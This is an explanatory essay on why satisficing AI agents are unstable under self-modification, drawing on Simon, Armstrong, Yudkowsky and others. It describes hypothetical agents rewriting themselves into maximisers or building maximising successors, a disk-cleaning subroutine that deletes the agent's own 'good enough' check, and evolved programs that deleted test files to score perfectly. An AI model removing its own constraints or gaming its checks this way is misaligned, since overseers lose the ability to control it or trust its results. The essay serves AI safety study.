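# Why satisficing is fragile under self-modification, and what subroutines that minimise resource use have to do with it

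## Satisficing, maximising and self-modification

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide when they cannot work out the best option. Researchers who study powerful artificial agents later became interested in it because an agent that tries to get as much of something as it can may go to extreme lengths, while an agent that needs only enough of it might not. But a capable agent can also alter itself, add new parts and build other agents, and its standard for what counts as enough does not obviously carry over to any of these.

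### Expected utility and the maximiser

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants by a *utility*: a number for each possible outcome, higher where the agent prefers the outcome more. An action rarely leads to one outcome for certain, so they multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action produces it, and add up the results. That sum is the action's *expected utility*. For an action A with possible outcomes o,

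EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A *maximiser* takes the available option with the highest expected utility, which here is taking the umbrella.

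A maximiser's choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unburdened. The three outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the maximiser leaves it. An agent that settled for anything worth at least 4 could take the umbrella or leave it in both versions.

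Theorists treat the maximiser as the standard picture of a rational agent partly because of a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets it out, if an agent's preferences meet three conditions, there is some utility function for which the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The first condition is that the agent can rank any two gambles and never ranks them in a circle. The second is that no gamble is infinitely better than another. The third is that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.

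### Simon's account of choice

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, has a clear view of their consequences and can calculate which is best. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, and he described simpler procedures they might use. In one of his examples, a man selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. He must take or refuse each offer before he sees the next, so he takes the first that meets his price. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he never has both offers at once.

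Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 lines of play. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried.

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), gives the plainest definition of satisficing. The decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. With experience, the aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. Simon distinguished this from a rule proposed by the economist George Stigler, under which a buyer weighs the cost of further search against its expected benefit. Stigler's buyer is still a maximiser who includes the cost of searching in the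 calculation, and needs estimates that a person in a complicated situation does not have.

### Why designers of powerful agents took it up

Simon's decision makers stop early because they lack the time and knowledge to go on, whereas designers of powerful agents would like an agent that stops early even though it could go on.

LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on a forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of an agent asked to paint one car pink. The person asking hopes it will paint one car and stop, but fears it will cover galaxies with pink-painted cars because each extra car raises its score slightly, even if only in the twentieth decimal place. The agent that stops shows *mild optimisation*, which means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme solutions. This is different from having little effect on the surroundings, because an agent could use every available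 resource to keep everything except the car exactly as it was, and it would still be optimising hard.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed mild optimisation among eight open problems and described the aim as an agent that would just "not try so hard". Giving an agent a limited goal does not guarantee this, because an agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips might still use all its resources to make sure that it had made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. Taylor and colleagues also observed that many AI systems of their day were mild only because they were weak, a safeguard that diminishes as systems improve.

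Satisficing looks like the natural remedy. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested having the agent satisfice expected reward, in Simon's sense, instead of maximising it. Whether this produces a mild agent depends a good deal on what "satisfice" means.

### Three rules that go by the same name

Suppose an outcome has a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan's expected utility is then the probability that it produces a pink car. The agent can think of four plans.

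| Plan | Probability of at least one pink car |
|---|---|
| Use up an old tin of paint from the garage | 0.80 |
| Buy paint, spray one car, look at the result | 0.96 |
| Do the same with three cars, in case one goes wrong | 0.999 |
| Seize every car within reach and paint them all | 0.9999 |

A *bounded-utility maximiser* maximises a utility that stops rising at some level. The pink-car utility has such a cap, since a second pink car adds nothing to it. A maximiser with this utility still picks the last plan, because 0.9999 is more than 0.999 and extra cars make it more likely that at least one exists. According to LessWrong, if for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses one more erg (a very small unit of energy), the agent will use up all the energy in the universe.

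Simon also used a pay-off of 1 or 0, but he avoided this problem because his decision maker looks for an option whose every possible outcome is satisfactory, which leaves nothing to improve. None of the four plans is certain to work, so someone has to choose whether success should be "as likely as possible", which leads back to seizing cars, or only "likely enough".

The *threshold rule*, the "likely enough" version, approves any policy whose expected utility is at least a fixed number θ. A policy is a plan for what to do in each situation that may come up. With θ at 0.95, the old tin of paint fails and the other three plans pass. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives an example in which utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9. The agent meets this target once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It does not go on to build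 more, as an ordinary maximiser would, or count its ten paperclips over and over, as a bounded-utility maximiser would. The threshold rule therefore permits the mild plan, but it also permits seizing every car, and it does not specify which approved plan to carry out.

Despite its reputation for caution, an agent with a threshold can be less cautious than a maximiser with capped utility. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of a gamble with a one in 10^100 chance of yielding 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is ten, so an agent with a threshold of nine may accept the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. A maximiser whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips values the gamble at almost zero and much prefers nine paperclips for certain.

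Simon defined satisficing as stopping at the first adequate option, which is a rule for conducting a search. The result depends on the order in which options turn up. The market determines that order for the man with the house, but for an agent that thinks up its own plans, something inside the agent determines it. Simon conceded that he had no theory to predict the order in which a chess player will examine moves. If buying paint is the first plan the pink-car agent thinks of, it buys paint. Taylor and colleagues describe an unlucky case in which a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and the first strategy it considers is to make as many as is physically possible. That strategy meets the requirement, so the search ends there. They note that Bostrom acknowledged the flaw.

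From here on, "satisficer" means an agent that follows the threshold rule, unless another reading is named. One reason for this choice is that the argument about self-modification developed around that rule. Another is that an agent that stops at the first plan to reach θ can only pick a plan the threshold rule allows, so the list of allowed plans shows the worst that such a search could find. The word can be defined differently. One of Armstrong's readers insisted that being satisfied belongs inside the utility function, which should rise to 9 and then stay flat. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility, and they soon agreed that they were arguing about terminology.

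### What counts as self-modification

The table leaves out an important class of plans, in which a capable agent whose goal is a pink car can start by modifying itself. *Self-modification* here means any change an agent makes to its own workings, including adding new parts or creating new agents.

The most direct form of self-modification is rewriting the decision rule. The pink-car agent replaces the line that accepts any plan scoring 0.95 or higher with one that picks the highest-scoring plan. The agent it becomes is its *successor*.

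An agent can also leave its main rule alone and add a *subroutine*, a part that carries out one job. This is a much smaller change, and an agent might make it many times a day. According to LessWrong, thinking is full of steps where taking the highest-ranking solution is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. A subroutine that plans the drive to the paint shop could return any route that gets there before closing time, or it could return the shortest route. An agent may install the shortest-route version without any thought of becoming a maximiser.

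Finally, the agent can build something separate, and any agent it builds also counts as its successor. One of Armstrong's readers objected that locking the agent's code would not be enough, because a satisficer that cannot modify itself could still build a maximiser. The reader added that a paperclip-making machine that copies itself would be very dangerous even if it were nowhere near a maximiser. Simple devices can also act on the world after their builder has left. LessWrong's example is a thermostat, which is hardly an agent of much consequence but continues to hold one part of the world at a particular temperature.

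A thermostat, a route planner and a rewritten mind belong together here because limiting one of them is of little use if the same pressure can come in through another. Taylor and colleagues describe a practical benefit of closing all these routes. If designers could build systems that did not try to modify themselves or outsource computation to the physical world, they could perhaps tune a system's abilities so that it could achieve good-enough results and no more. Without that assurance, a system with modest abilities might acquire more resources and start to maximise.

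### An agent with one car and one disk

Suppose the pink-car agent, which must paint one car pink and follows the threshold rule with θ = 0.95, keeps its plans, logs and backups on a disk of limited size. If the disk fills up, the agent can no longer record what it has done or recover from a mistake, so free space affects its chance of painting the car pink. Under a rule in Simon's 1955 paper, a result is satisfactory when each of several quantities reaches its own level. For this agent, those levels could be a 95 per cent chance of a pink car and enough free space for tomorrow's logs.

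Somebody, or some part of the agent, has to manage the disk, and Simon's work on dividing large problems into subgoals is relevant here. In 1934 and 1935 he studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose, but they constantly quarrelled about whether to spend money on maintenance or on play supervision. One saw a playground as a green place in a crowded city, while the other saw it as somewhere for children to play with adult help. Neither could trace how a dollar spent on either activity served the common purpose, so each judged spending by a more immediate goal of his own. Simon came to see this as a general way of coping with problems too large to solve whole. People replace a broad goal with subgoals that they can observe and measure, and divide the work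 among specialists.

An agent that settles for "good enough" may have subroutines that don't, and may build or become something that doesn't. Suppose an agent wants a 95 per cent chance of a pink car and also has to keep a disk in order. It has reason to divide this work among subroutines. It is hard to measure how much a single log file contributes to the chance of a pink car but easy to count the bytes on the disk, so a subroutine that frees space could well be scored on that count alone, with no level defined as low enough. The agent may also consider handing the painting over to a successor, and its threshold rule checks only whether the car is likely enough to end up pink. A decision rule is reflectively stable if it approves only of successors that follow the same rule, but the definition of the threshold rule doesn't mention successors.

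## Why a threshold rule permits building a maximiser

### Why a cap on utility does not limit effort

An agent whose utility is capped can still keep raising the probability that it reaches the cap. That is why a maximiser with the pink-car utility still seizes every car within reach. Suppose buying paint and spraying one car fails 4 per cent of the time, and each extra precaution (a spare tin, a second car, a guard on the garage) halves the remaining chance of failure. Ten precautions reduce it to about 0.004 per cent. The twentieth adds less than a ten-millionth of a unit of expected utility, but the maximiser still takes it because nothing in its utility function counts against it. The maximiser would stop only if it were certain of success, which an agent in an uncertain world never is.

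Readers of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* proposed ways round this. One was to penalise every paperclip above a target of nine, so that the agent would avoid becoming a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong replied that such an agent still maximises its chance of having exactly nine. It might take over the universe to set up better and better checks against a miscount or an accidental tenth clip, and then make its nine clips shortly before the universe ran down. Another reader wanted the agent to maximise the probability that its utility ends up above some level. But that agent is an ordinary maximiser of a second utility, which is 1 when the original one is above the level and 0 when it isn't. This second utility has the same shape as the pink-car utility, and so the same problem.

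### The threshold rule and its successors

The threshold rule removes the pressure to gain one more decimal place, because it asks only whether a policy is good enough. If Π is the set of policies open to the agent, the rule approves the set

A(θ) = { π in Π : EU(π) ≥ θ }

and the agent may carry out any member of it.

For any θ, if A(θ) contains a policy, it also contains the best one, because the best policy scores at least as high as every other. This matters more because Π includes not only plans for painting but also policies that begin with the agent changing itself or building something.

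Two terms describe how a decision rule deals with such policies. A rule is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of building successors that follow the same rule, and *reflectively stable* if it approves of building only those. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips, whose goal is stable because it builds only successors that also care about paperclips. A satisficer is not stable, because it may build a maximiser if it expects the results to be good enough. Stability isn't good in itself, since it can also preserve a harmful goal, but a designer who wants a mild agent needs the mildness to survive the agent's first change to itself.

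### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's 2011 argument that the threshold rule lacks this protection fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. The threshold rule approves any policy whose expected utility is at least θ.
2. A maximiser of U does at least as well by U as an equally able satisficer.
3. Becoming a maximiser is cheap.
4. So if the satisficer has any strategy that reaches θ, becoming a maximiser will normally reach θ too, and the rule approves it.

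The reason for premise 2 is that a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes one with lower expected utility. One of Armstrong's readers doubted this, because a satisficer might turn down lottery tickets that a maximiser would buy for their expected winnings. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer can be more averse to risk, but answered that this is why it is worse at obtaining expected utility. The premise concerns only performance as measured by U. A maximiser that does better by this measure can still do far worse by the standards of the people who wrote U, which is why they wanted a satisficer.

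How cheap the change has to be depends on the agent's *slack*, the amount by which a policy's expected utility exceeds θ. Call the satisficer's existing strategy S, and let c be the expected utility lost in making the change. Once the change is complete, the maximiser can carry out S or something better, so

EU(become a maximiser) ≥ EU(S) − c

and the rule is certain to approve whenever c is no more than the slack of S. The maximiser's better plans widen the margin further. Suppose the pink-car agent would get 0.96 by buying paint, a maximiser would get 0.9999, and the rewrite has some chance r of wrecking the agent, so that no car gets painted. The rule approves the rewrite as long as 0.9999 × (1 − r) is at least 0.95, which allows r to be almost 5 per cent.

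Armstrong also said that, for an agent able to improve itself, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to carry out a complicated strategy. The threshold rule alone does not favour easier strategies, so this ease would make the rewrite likely only if the agent also had something like a search that tries short plans first. How likely the rewrite is remains a separate question. One of his readers saw the danger in the agent building a maximiser rather than becoming one. He wrote that a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to build a maximising helper that gathers resources, and that the helper may carry on unsupervised once its builder is satisfied.

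### Penalties, failures and agents that already have enough

Armstrong allowed an exception to premise 2 for cases where other agents penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser. If the paint shop inspects its customers' code and refuses to serve maximisers, becoming one could push the chance of a pink car below 0.95. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is a set of preliminary proofs about which agents have reason to change themselves. It rules out such cases by assuming fairness, which means that success may depend on what an agent does but not on how it thinks. On this account, it is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could have walked another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python.

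The exception is also narrower than it may look, because the inequality fails only when others react to the decision rule itself. To do that, they need some way of finding out what the rule is. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer would make only modest demands, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But a maximiser can foresee opposition too, and it will keep its demands modest for as long as that gives it the best chance of success.

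Self-modification can also go wrong, but the risk is limited for a perfect maximiser. Everitt and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that every later policy such an agent adopts is also optimal. The proof assumes that the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its present utility function, and that neither its utility nor its beliefs depend on the modification itself.

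Agents that fall slightly short of the optimum have no such guarantee, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed. In their model an agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and it discounts the future by multiplying the value of each further step of delay by a factor γ. A loss of δ at step t therefore looks like a loss of only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. If the agent's opening choice can fall short of the best by ε, the expected loss by step t can grow to

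ε / γ^(t−1)

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose.

With γ at 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10. A policy that works perfectly for 44 steps and then rewrites itself into one that earns nothing from then on loses only 0.097, as the agent initially values it, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.1 may adopt it. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human can correct it. They also found that perfect maximisers with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function lose no more with self-modification than without it, so the growing loss comes from imperfect optimisation.

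The same arithmetic applies to a threshold rule, with slack replacing ε. With a threshold of 9 in this example, the rule permits a policy that is useless from the 23rd step onwards. A satisficer may accept any risk that its slack covers, even one that a maximiser would avoid because the expected gain doesn't outweigh it. The chance of a botched rewrite is therefore a poor reason to expect a satisficer not to modify itself.

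A reader asked Armstrong why an agent that already expects enough utility would act at all. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would by itself satisfy the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not. He added that if staying a satisficer were enough for ever, the agent would do only that and never get anything done. This shows that the agent has to do something, but not that it has to rewrite itself. The pink-car agent can buy paint, spray the car and stop, with an expected utility of 0.96. When a mild plan clears θ, the rule permits both that plan and the rewrite, so the "want" in the title of Armstrong's post is stronger than his premises support.

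A threshold rule does not make the agent prefer plans that keep it satisfied. Someone in the thread argued that a satisficer would prefer a certain 20 paperclips to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an astronomically large number and a 10 per cent chance of none, because the gamble might leave it with too few. But the rule permits the gamble, because its expected utility is above the threshold at the moment of choice. Adding a requirement that expected utility must never fall below θ later makes matters worse. The agent could then blind itself or switch itself off once it had reached the threshold, because an agent that receives no new information never has to lower its estimate.

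Another objection was that an agent with several targets can't just maximise one of them, because that could ruin the others. Armstrong answered that two requirements, E(U1) > N1 and E(U2) > N2, reduce to a single one, E(U3) > 0, where U3 is the smaller of U1 − N1 and U2 − N2. The single requirement is actually stricter than the pair. Suppose a coin toss decides which quantity ends up 2 above its target and which ends up 1 below. Each then averages half a unit above target, but the smaller of the two surpluses is always −1. The objection does restrict which maximisers the rule will approve. An agent that needs both a pink car and free disk space isn't generally permitted to become a maximiser that cares only about cars, but it can become one that takes both into account, if that maximiser meets both targets.

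### The game-show case

So far the rule has only permitted the rewrite, but a commenter called BruceyB devised a case in which it rules out the alternative. Sally the Satisficer appears on a game show that begins with a fair coin toss. Her utility is the number of paperclips she wins, and her target is 9. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10.

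Before the toss, Sally works out what will happen if she keeps her present rule. Should she win, the offer of 9 will meet her target and she will take it. A maximiser in her place would hold out for 10. The two expectations are

satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Remaining a satisficer falls short of 9 and becoming a maximiser reaches it exactly, so Sally rewrites herself.

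The threshold rule would also let Sally refuse the 9, since 10 is above her target as well. BruceyB assumed that she takes the first adequate offer, as Simon's house seller does. If she instead refuses with probability p, her expectation before the toss is 8.5 + p/2, which reaches 9 only when p is 1, so her present rule fails its own test if there is any doubt that she will refuse.

The problem arises because Sally applies the same target before and after the toss. Before it, the 10 she might win has to make up for the 8 she might get instead. Once she has won, the losing branch no longer counts, and 9 seems enough. Armstrong added the case to his post as one where becoming a maximiser is the only good strategy, but a smaller change would also work. Sally could raise her target to 10 for the rest of the show or commit to refusing the first offer, and either would bring her expectation to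 9. The case shows that she can't keep her present rule, but not that she needs to become a maximiser in everything she does.

### Choosing the whole strategy in advance

Sally could also avoid the problem by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and following it. "Accept the first offer" is worth 8.5 and "refuse the first offer" is worth 9, so the threshold rule approves only the second, and she doesn't need to rewrite herself. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* always decides this way, by asking what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

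Armstrong accepted the point but concluded instead that a satisficer of this kind already behaves like a maximiser. That is true of Sally with a target of 9, because 9 is the most any strategy yields. With a target of 8.75, she could refuse the first offer with any probability from one half upwards, while a maximiser would always refuse it. One of Armstrong's readers noted that when several strategies meet the threshold, the satisficer can still choose among them in its original way.

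Demski and colleagues prove that a maximiser that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided that the world is fair in their sense. For every self-modifying policy, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification, and in a fair world the two have the same expected utility. The same reasoning applies to the threshold rule. If a self-modifying policy reaches θ, so does its equivalent, so a satisficer that chooses whole policies in a fair world never has to rewrite itself. But because both policies reach θ, the rule still permits the self-modifying one.

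Demski and colleagues call their own result unsatisfying because it assumes an agent chooses its response to every situation in one calculation, which no powerful agent could feasibly do. Armstrong suggested that an agent unsure whether it could work out all the right strategies in advance might become a maximiser as a precaution.

Maximisers that decide one step at a time can also face pressure to rewrite themselves. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. An agent that maximises each press separately may choose red because it expects to choose red on the other turn. It would then have a reason to change itself into an agent that chooses both presses together. So the pressure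 on Sally to rewrite herself comes partly from deciding one step at a time, and not only from satisficing.

### Putting satisfaction inside the utility function

The reader who wanted satisfaction to be part of the utility function was objecting to more than terminology. He compared Armstrong's satisficer to an "honest man" who wants as much money as possible and lives under the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. Anyone would expect such a man to do so. Likewise, if an agent's utility keeps rising with every paperclip while a separate rule sets nine as enough, the rule is imposed from outside, and the agent will drop it if it can.

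An agent with the flat-topped utility he proposed gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximiser. In the game show, every strategy open to it is worth 8.5, so it has no reason to change. He also suggested a utility of 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with that utility would avoid becoming a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would exceed that range. Armstrong's later doubly bounded satisficer also puts both a floor and a ceiling on expected utility.

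The objection is right that the effect depends on the agent's rule accepting outcomes that its utility function ranks below others. But a flat-topped utility function, which removes this mismatch, turns the agent into the capped maximiser from the start of this section. As Armstrong pointed out, that agent is already a maximiser, so it no longer wants to become one.

### Consistent, stable or neither

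Writers disagree about how badly the threshold rule fails. LessWrong's entry on mild optimisation describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because the rule permits a satisficer to build another satisficer but may equally permit it to build a maximiser. Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion. Armstrong wrote in 2017 that satisficing is not even consistent.

Most of the difference comes from the game show. Suppose Sally decides step by step and takes the first adequate offer. Becoming a maximiser is worth 9 whatever her target is. Keeping her rule is worth 8.5 if her target is 8.5 or 9, because she accepts the offer of 9. If her target is 9.5, she turns that offer down and gets 10, so keeping the rule is worth 9.

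| Sally's target | Keep the rule | Become a maximiser | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Worth 8.5, passes | Worth 9, passes | Consistent but not stable |
| 9 | Worth 8.5, fails | Worth 9, passes | Neither consistent nor stable |
| 9.5 | Worth 9, fails | Worth 9, fails | Nothing passes |

Sally can approve a successor who satisfices as she does if the target is 8.5, but not if it is 9. Such approval is all that LessWrong and Yudkowsky require for consistency. In the last row the rule permits no option, so Sally needs a default, such as staying at home.

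"Consistent" also has a stricter sense. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. By that standard, a single case like Sally's makes the step-by-step satisficer inconsistent, no matter how often it would keep its rule in other cases. LessWrong's verdict is correct when a satisficing successor can reach θ, and Armstrong is right to deny that one always can. Neither account should reassure a designer much, because the rule is unstable on both.

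### The cost of leaving slack

A threshold rule also lets an agent fail at its task needlessly. Suppose θ is 0.95, and the agent has a policy X worth 0.98 and a policy Y worth 0. If it follows Y with probability p and X otherwise, its expected utility is 0.98 × (1 − p), which is at least 0.95 as long as p is no more than about 3 per cent. The rule therefore permits the agent to abandon its task about once in every 33 attempts. Y could be anything that leaves no car pink, including building an agent with an unrelated goal.

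Raising θ reduces the waste. At 0.97 the agent can mix in only about 1 per cent of Y, and at 0.98 it can mix in none. But if X is the best policy available, an agent with a threshold of 0.98 can do only what a maximiser would do. Lowering θ allows the milder plans again, but it also allows the waste, and it never excludes the maximiser.

Satisficing is still attractive in practice, because an agent with limited computing power can't calculate the expected utility of every possible action, as literal maximising would require. Another candidate is the *meliorizer*, which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. This stops it from trading a good policy for a worse one, but becoming a maximiser may itself count as an improvement, so the meliorizer isn't stable either. Finding a better rule than these is called the "other-izer" problem, which LessWrong lists as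 open. A solution would have to be reflectively stable and workable for an agent with limited resources. For a mild agent, it would also need an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimises, and that setting would have to persist when the agent modifies itself.

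## Subroutines that push hard on a narrow score

An agent can stop being mild without rewriting its decision rule or building a successor. It can still accept any good-enough plan at the top level while one of its subroutines minimises a single number. The pink-car agent's disk cleaner does this if it ranks its options only by how many bytes they leave on the disk.

### How such a part gets in

Suppose a programmer is writing the cleaner. It will list the things it could delete, estimate how much space would still be in use after each deletion, and pick one option. Picking the lowest estimate or an adequate one takes a single line of code, but for an adequate one the programmer also has to decide how full the disk may be, change that limit when the disk or the workload changes, and choose what happens if no option meets it. Minimising the space in use avoids these decisions, so a cleaner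 with no stopping point is often easier to write.

An agent that writes its own subroutines has the same reason to leave the number out. A full disk puts the painting at risk, so almost any competent cleaner makes a pink car more likely. The threshold rule only requires the chance of a pink car to be at least 0.95, so a cleaner that stops at 60 gigabytes and one that never stops can both pass.

*Can we just make it lazy?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the familiar warning that even a lazy AI may build a harder-working mind to do its job. Adding a subroutine is far easier than building a mind. According to LessWrong, a satisficer can be trusted to stay mild only if every step of its thinking runs on fixed, known algorithms that satisfice, and if it cannot set up any further computation more complicated than a pocket calculator's.

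### Four ways to clean a disk

The figures in this example are invented. The pink-car agent has a threshold of 0.95, and its cleaner is choosing between four plans.

| Plan | Space in use | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 GB | 0.99 |
| Drop the caches | 50 GB | 0.99 |
| Drop the caches, logs and backups | 20 GB | 0.97 |
| Drop all of those and the code that checks for "good enough" | 19.9 GB | 0.96 |

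Caches are copies of data that the agent can fetch or compute again, so deleting them does no harm here. Deleting logs and backups makes the agent slightly less likely to recover if the painting goes wrong, and deleting the check adds a little more risk. All four plans have an expected utility above 0.95, so they all pass the threshold rule, and a cleaner that minimises disk usage picks the one that reduces usage to 19.9 GB. A cleaner that only has to get usage below 60 GB works down the same list and stops after deleting the caches.

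To save its last 0.1 GB, the minimising cleaner lowers the chance of a pink car from 0.97 to 0.96. Nobody who cared about the car would make that trade, but the rule treats the two probabilities alike, and the cleaner's own score contains no term for the car.

If c(π) is the disk space that policy π leaves in use, the agent and its cleaner together solve the problem

minimise c(π) subject to EU(π) ≥ θ

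The threshold rule supplies only the condition on the right, which defines the set of approved policies, A(θ). The cleaner then searches that set for the policy with the smallest c. So the combined system optimises disk space as far as its cleaner can, even though its top-level rule only satisfices. The space it saves reduces its slack above θ. Dropping only the caches leaves a slack of 0.04, and deleting the check as well leaves 0.01.

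Suppose the agent instead weighed disk space against the car by subtracting a fixed amount of utility for each gigabyte in use. Deleting the logs and backups saves 30 GB but loses 0.02 utility, so it would be worthwhile only if the penalty were more than about 0.0007 per gigabyte. Deleting the check saves 0.1 GB but loses 0.01 utility, so the penalty would have to be more than 0.1 per gigabyte, about 150 times as much. The cleaner under a threshold has no such penalty, so it will use up any amount of slack for any saving, however small. Adding a penalty fixes this, but an agent that takes the plan with the best combined score is a maximiser again, and the designer has to set the penalty correctly.

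The target of 60 GB only partly solves the problem, because the result again depends on the order of the search. Three of the plans leave less than 60 GB in use, including the one that deletes the check, and the cleaner settles on the caches only because it reaches that plan first. The target only removes the pressure to keep searching once the cleaner has found an adequate plan.

### Spending the slack

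A designer who wants a milder agent might lower θ, so that the agent does not have to work so hard to make sure of the car. If the agent contains a minimising cleaner, this has the unwelcome side effect of letting the cleaner drop more. At a threshold of 0.98 the cleaner can drop only the caches. At 0.965 it can also drop the logs and backups, and at 0.95 it can drop the check as well. In general, lowering θ never removes a policy from A(θ) and may add some, so the smallest c in the set either stays the same or falls.

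Lotteries make the problem worse. The threshold rule alone allows an agent to mix a small chance of a worthless plan into a good one, and the cleaner's score gives it a reason to. Suppose the cleaner erases the whole disk, a plan with an expected utility of 0, about 2 per cent of the time and otherwise drops the caches, logs and backups. Expected utility stays at 0.95, and the average space in use falls to about 19.6 GB, less than 19.9 GB. A cleaner that minimises average disk usage would therefore erase the whole disk about once every 48 cleanings.

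The agent can also fall below its threshold when several parts use up the same slack. Suppose a scheduler that minimises running time and a cleaner that minimises disk space each propose a change that lowers expected utility by 0.03 from the original 0.99. If the agent checks each change against its original state, both come out at 0.96 and pass. If the losses add up, making both changes leaves the agent at 0.93, below its threshold. Checking the whole agent again after each change would prevent this, but the part that proposes its change first would then get nearly all the slack.

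### When the check itself is worth deleting

The cleaner deletes the code that checks for "good enough" because it takes up space, just as it would delete a cache. It doesn't have to be trying to escape supervision. The next time it runs, nothing checks its plans against the 0.95 threshold, and the plan that leaves the least disk space in use is to erase the disk. The agent now contains an unconstrained minimiser, even though it never set out to become a maximiser.

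The estimate of 0.96 can be accurate even if removing the check leads to an empty disk. If the cleaner runs again before the car is finished, the plan fails, and an accurate forecast would be lower. But if it runs again a week later, the forecast can still be 0.96, because a utility function about one pink car puts no value on anything that happens afterwards. An agent with continuing duties does count the damage, but if it discounts the future, like the agents that Tětek and colleagues studied, it gives the damage less weight the later it comes. So the agent has a reason to keep the check only if removing it would do damage within the period its utility function covers. A designer could prevent the cleaner from removing the check, but this would not protect the backups.

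Something close to this has happened in a far simpler system. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by copying them with random changes and keeping those that score best. In one experiment, programs scored well if their output was close to an ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all the others. Evolution of this kind doesn't plan ahead, so the deletion came from a random change and required no understanding of the test.

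### When hard optimisation does no harm

Computers routinely minimise things without trouble, so banning every minimising part would be excessive. Yudkowsky has proposed that, in an agent with a limited task, no part may look for the best solution to any problem whose model the agent learned, even if the solution is confined in space and time and the search is short. A part may only look for an adequate solution and must stop when it has one. The rule exempts the safe cases, in which a part searches a small formal space of options that the programmers knew when they compiled the program.

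His reason is that a hard search tends to end at an extreme solution. Other quantities that correlate with the score also become extreme there, and extreme conditions are more likely to break something. On the disk, the number of bytes correlates with how much the agent can remember and how well it can recover, so a plan that keeps extremely few bytes leaves the agent with very little to recover from.

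A file compressor falls under the exception. Suppose a file contains only the letters a, b, c and d, which make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the text. A simple code gives every letter two bits. Huffman's method, a standard technique, gives a one bit, b two bits, and c and d three bits each, for an average of 1.75 bits per letter. No other code that assigns each letter its own string of bits and can be decoded without ambiguity has a lower average. The compressor can go all the way to the minimum because it chooses only among codes that reproduce the file exactly, and none of them deletes a backup or touches another program.

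A cleaner that plans with a learned model of its surroundings has many more options. It could delete another user's files, shut down the programs that write logs, or alter the tool that reports disk usage so that it always returns zero. Each would lower the number the cleaner is built to minimise. The programmers cannot review these options in advance, because the cleaner generates them from whatever its model contains.

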